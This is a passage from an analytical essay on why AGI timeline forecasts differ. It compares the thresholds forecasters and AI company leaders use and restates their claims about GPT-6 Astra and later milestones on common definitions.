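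Forecasters can also disagree widely even when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours reports a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition of general AI, gave a median 25 percent chance of it arriving by 2048. Their even-odds date was therefore after 2048, at least 17 years later than the Metaculus median of 2030. However, they answered before ChatGPT and four years of further progress.

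### Epoch AI and the skill of the judge

The human threshold in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecasting method, is writing that a judge can't distinguish from a human's, even in a text as long as a scientific paper. The method estimates how much computation it would take to train a model that meets this threshold. Each word from a better model gives the judge less evidence, so the judge needs a longer passage to tell that the writer isn't human. Human judges need more text than a perfect judge would, and one parameter sets how many times more.

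Changing that parameter has a large effect. If the judge needs only half as much text, each word the model writes can contain only half as much evidence that a machine wrote it. Under the scaling laws known at the time, the avoidable part of a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. Halving that error therefore takes 2<sup>1/0.15</sup>, or about 100, times as much computation. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate Greenblatt uses, a judge who is twice as good delays the date by about 1.7 years.

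The parameter describes the person checking the work, so it isn't quite the reference class, which is the person whose work the machine must equal. The choice of text determines the reference class. A model that passes for an average scientist over a whole paper may still fall short of a great one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts recent AGI dates from two outside forecasters. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI also compares respondents to the survey on 2025, who had all dated the same version of HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The respondents gave different dates despite sharing a definition and a fairly accurate view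 of the coming year, so their disagreement must be about what happens after that year.

### One group of forecasters, several thresholds

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come closest to the clean test, because the same people use one model to date several milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The step from AC to SAR changes the comparison group from a company's own engineers to the world's best researchers, but it also changes the work from coding to research. SAR and TED-AI are both defined against the best people, so the step between them widens the range of tasks, from AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks.

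In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November every forecaster in the group thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. For a forecaster at the upper end of that range, the median dates for SAR and TED-AI both fall before 2028, so widening the task from AI research to nearly all mental work adds less than a year to the median date.

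The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic's current AI progress is about twice the historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast.

That figure matters for the reference class because of how the group's model treats *research taste*, the skill of choosing informative experiments. The model places AI on the human range of taste and estimates how quickly it moves up. The evidence for the distance from the median to the top researcher is thin because it comes from a survey with 12 respondents. AI's speed over that distance also changes, because AI with better taste speeds up AI research, which in turn improves its taste.

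Suppose the crossing would take 12 months at the historical pace. At 1.7 times that pace, it would take about 7 months. If the pace rose steadily from 1.7 to 3 times the historical pace during the crossing, it would take about 5 months.

One run of the actual model gives a similar figure. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median dates were September 2026 for AI matching the taste of a median researcher and February 2027 for SAR. That five-month gap is far shorter than the 2.1 years that Greenblatt's constant rate implies for moving from the median to three standard deviations above it.

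There are good reasons not to rely on the five-month figure. AI may have passed the median researcher some time before September. SAR also describes a whole AI workforce, and a company might prefer a huge number of fast AI researchers to the best human team even if none of them had the best human's taste. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the filter keeps only futures in which nearly everything went fast. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later. A simpler extrapolation, with no further acceleration from automation, puts SAR in July or September 2027.

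Kokotajlo's date for SAR moved forward by more than a year between August and November, although the definition of SAR stayed the same. New evidence about the speed of research shifted his date by more than the gap between the median-researcher and top-researcher dates in the conditional run.

The gaps in the table are differences between median dates, except for Müller and Bostrom's, which is the straight-line estimate.

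| Source | Thresholds compared | Gap in years | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Human workers (HLMI) and human workers (FAOL) | 69 | Tasks or occupations; earlier questions; instruction about disruption |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 round | Novices and professional testers at Atari games | 2.2 | Half or all of the games; 20-minute limit for novices' item only |
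| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Publishable theorems and famous unsolved problems | 5 | Routine output or a single success |
| Müller and Bostrom | Typical human and every human, in most professions | About 19 | AI must "greatly" surpass every human |
| Baum and colleagues, reported by Müller and Bostrom | Nine-year-old and Nobel-level scientist | 15 | School exam or original research |
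| Metaculus | Typical college-educated human and "at least some humans" | 3.2 | Robotic assembly; harder Turing test; different exams |
| Lifland and colleagues, conditional run | Median researcher and SAR | About 0.4 | One skill or a whole AI workforce; only fast futures kept |
| Lifland and colleagues, November forecasts | Best researchers (SAR) and top experts (TED-AI) | Under 1 for the most confident forecasters | AI research or virtually all cognitive tasks |

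## Claims by AI company leaders that differ through their definitions

The heads of AI companies date AGI more often than they define it. In the autumn of 2026 some of them said that it had arrived, while others expected it in 2028 or later. A reader can check in three steps whether two such speakers disagree about AI or about a word:

1. Write down each speaker's threshold: which people the AI must match, at which tasks and on what evidence. If the speaker hasn't said, infer it from other remarks and label it as inferred.
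2. Restate both forecasts on the same threshold.
3. Look for any remaining difference in what the speakers expect AI systems to do, and by when.

If no difference remains, the dispute was about definitions. Often the speakers haven't said enough for anyone to carry out the second step, so nobody can tell whether they disagree.

Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser also quotes, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet, so today's models don't qualify. Agüera y Arcas sets the threshold by breadth of ability, and Bach by how efficiently a system learns. Both could agree that the models do a great many things and needed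 an enormous amount of text to learn them, and their quoted remarks contain no conflicting predictions.

### Brockman and Huang in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which has an AGI conference and journal, examined both claims a few days later and found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

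Readers must therefore infer their thresholds. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This predicts people's opinions and doesn't specify a level of ability. He had been more specific in the spring. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting AGI within a couple of years, still "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that at the launch he again linked the "AGI era" to computer use, meaning that the model operates software as a person would.

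Astra probably doesn't meet the standard Brockman described in the spring. According to OpenAI's figures, which the AGI Society lists, it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. It scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on real freelance projects. Unless those tests consist mostly of unusually hard tasks, a model that fails this often can't yet do almost everything. Brockman's September claim therefore seems to rely on a lower standard than the one he described in the spring.

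The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes a different definition to Brockman: OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". This phrase does little to clarify the comparison. When Information Age put it to Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, she asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

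Huang had already declared once, in March, that AGI had been achieved. Fortune (2026) reported that he was responding to the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose test for AGI was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang said an AI could not run Nvidia, according to TechSpot (2026). Fridman's test has a demanding human reference class, because very few people have built a billion-dollar company, but it is very narrow, since one success in one line of work would be enough. On an earnings call, Huang also called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, a standard that a chess computer would meet.

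Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Huang's remarks don't include a claim that Astra can do everything an eight-year-old can, so the two may well agree on whether it meets Walsh's threshold, even though their statements seem to contradict each other.

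### GPT-6 Astra on the proposed tests

The AGI Society then compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that nobody has yet evaluated Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

One of the results does have a clear human reference class. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation behind the benchmark first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96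 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This puts it above the average-adult threshold for this kind of task. The baseline is a little stricter than average-adult performance on levels that some people failed to finish, because it leaves those people out.

Astra scored 99.9 percent when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and the comparison with people comes from that set-up. Under the standard conditions, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, it scored 62.7 percent. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 attempts by human players at the $12.78 per game that ARC Prize spent on them before bonuses. That cost could change the conclusion under a definition like HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

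ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Someone whose definition requires only ordinary human performance at learning new puzzles can call Astra AGI on the same evidence.

The AGI Society also cautions that claims about AGI can refer to different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. "OpenAI has AGI" and "Astra is AGI" are therefore separate claims, and the first step must include recording which one the speaker made.

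### What speakers may gain from the bar they choose

Both Huang and OpenAI have money at stake. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. In his post, Huang promised that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would soon come online. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion when its head called the data centre's home town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh argues that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

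Other evidence suggests that the gain was modest, or that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it very hard. According to the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the market didn't care. OpenAI left "AGI" out of its official launch posts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and on the day of Huang's post its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. Declaring AGI also no longer has contractual force. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain a clause that depended on AGI, but Brockman now calls the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

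People can also benefit from setting a high bar for AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied to Huang that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage had set as a test. Eight successes would count as strong evidence of generality. The tasks are also the terms of a bet, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI.

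None of these interests shows that a claim is false. 80,000 Hours warns that company leaders have incentives to hype their work, but also notes that they have the best view of the next generation of systems.

### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* converts this to 2028 or 2029.

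He has also proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Hardly any physicist could have passed, so for this task the bar is above the top-expert threshold.

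The two criteria don't fully match. A system might rediscover general relativity and still fail at something Walsh's eight-year-old can do, so it could pass the test without having the full range of human abilities. Hassabis probably means the test as a check on the ability he considers hardest to build. He has long said that AI should invent its own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. AI's proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 therefore don't establish that it has this ability, because people had already posed the problems. The test would also be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and a system could fail for lack of data.

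Hassabis's claims mostly don't conflict with Brockman's and Huang's when all of them are judged by Hassabis's threshold. Neither Brockman nor Huang has said that Astra could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911, and in his October remarks Hassabis didn't deny anything specific that OpenAI reported about Astra. Hassabis and Brockman would disagree if Brockman expected a model to pass the Einstein test in 2027, but he hasn't given a date for that.

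Hassabis's own estimate changed during the year. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away, give or take a year. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to April 2029, about 14 months earlier. If his definition stayed the same, the date moved because he had changed his mind about AI. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so exactly how his estimate changed is uncertain.

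### Legg and Amodei

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". Minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that people can typically do, which is close to the average-adult threshold applied across a wide range of tasks. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, which is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. If Legg gave a date for minimal AGI and a newspaper printed it beside Hassabis's date for AGI, they could appear to disagree by years even if they made the same predictions about future systems. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, Astra may not meet even the minimal definition.

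Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "powerful AI" and pegs it to the ability of Nobel Prize winners. At Davos in January 2025 he used a slightly different formula, which Kanchwala quotes. He gave AI two or three years to become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This sounds like Hassabis's forecast, but Amodei made his 21 months earlier. The thresholds differ as well:

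| Speaker | Threshold | Stated or inferred | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Inferred from remarks in spring 2026 | September 2026 |
| Huang | Building one billion-dollar company, or "certain tasks" | Inferred; the first is Fridman's test | Already reached by March 2026 |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Stated | January 2027 to January 2028 |
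| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Stated | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Amodei's formula uses "almost" twice, so it allows for some people who are still better than the AI and some tasks it can't do. Hassabis's definition has no such allowance. The two men agree if Amodei thinks AI would need another 21 months to close the remaining gaps, but they disagree about the pace of progress by a year and a half if he thinks it would need only three months. The quoted forecasts don't settle which is the case, and interviewers sometimes blur the difference between the definitions. On a World Economic Forum podcast with both men, the host introduced AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is closer to Amodei's formula than to Hassabis's.

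### Disagreements that remain after restating

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that unclear definitions cause only part of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. RAND bases this on a reading of the literature and doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Language models did the primary drafting of the report, which human researchers directed, checked and revised.

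The report separates three stages that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, then companies use it, and then it measurably changes society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, although software can spread much faster.

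Some disputes remain even when both sides use the same threshold and discuss the same stage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to determine how quickly its effects occur. Part of their disagreement with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon is therefore about RAND's later stages, and careful wording could resolve that part.

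The remaining disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028. Even if both sides adopted that threshold and assumed that AI had taken over most AI research, they would still disagree about how soon AI would catch up on open-ended work. Researchers could test these predictions by tracking AI's results on long, loosely specified projects against its results in mathematics and coding.

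Definitions also matter more when the target is close, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026. If two thresholds are three years apart, a forecaster who expects the lower one in 40 years expects the higher one in 43. That is only 7.5 percent further away, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in such a forecast. A forecaster who expects the lower one in two years expects the higher one in five, which is two and a half times as far away, and a government could use the three years in between to pass a law or train new inspectors.

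The arithmetic assumes that the gap stays at three years, but the fast progress behind a two-year forecast usually shortens the gap too. If everything went 20 times as fast, the 40 years would become two and the three years would become about eight weeks, which is still 7.5 percent of the forecast. The AI Futures Project's conditional run falls between these two cases, since its five months from the median researcher to SAR would add about a fifth to a two-year forecast. Irving's point therefore probably applies most to gaps that come from the breadth of tasks required, because faster progress on computer work may do little to shorten the wait for a robot that can assemble a model car.
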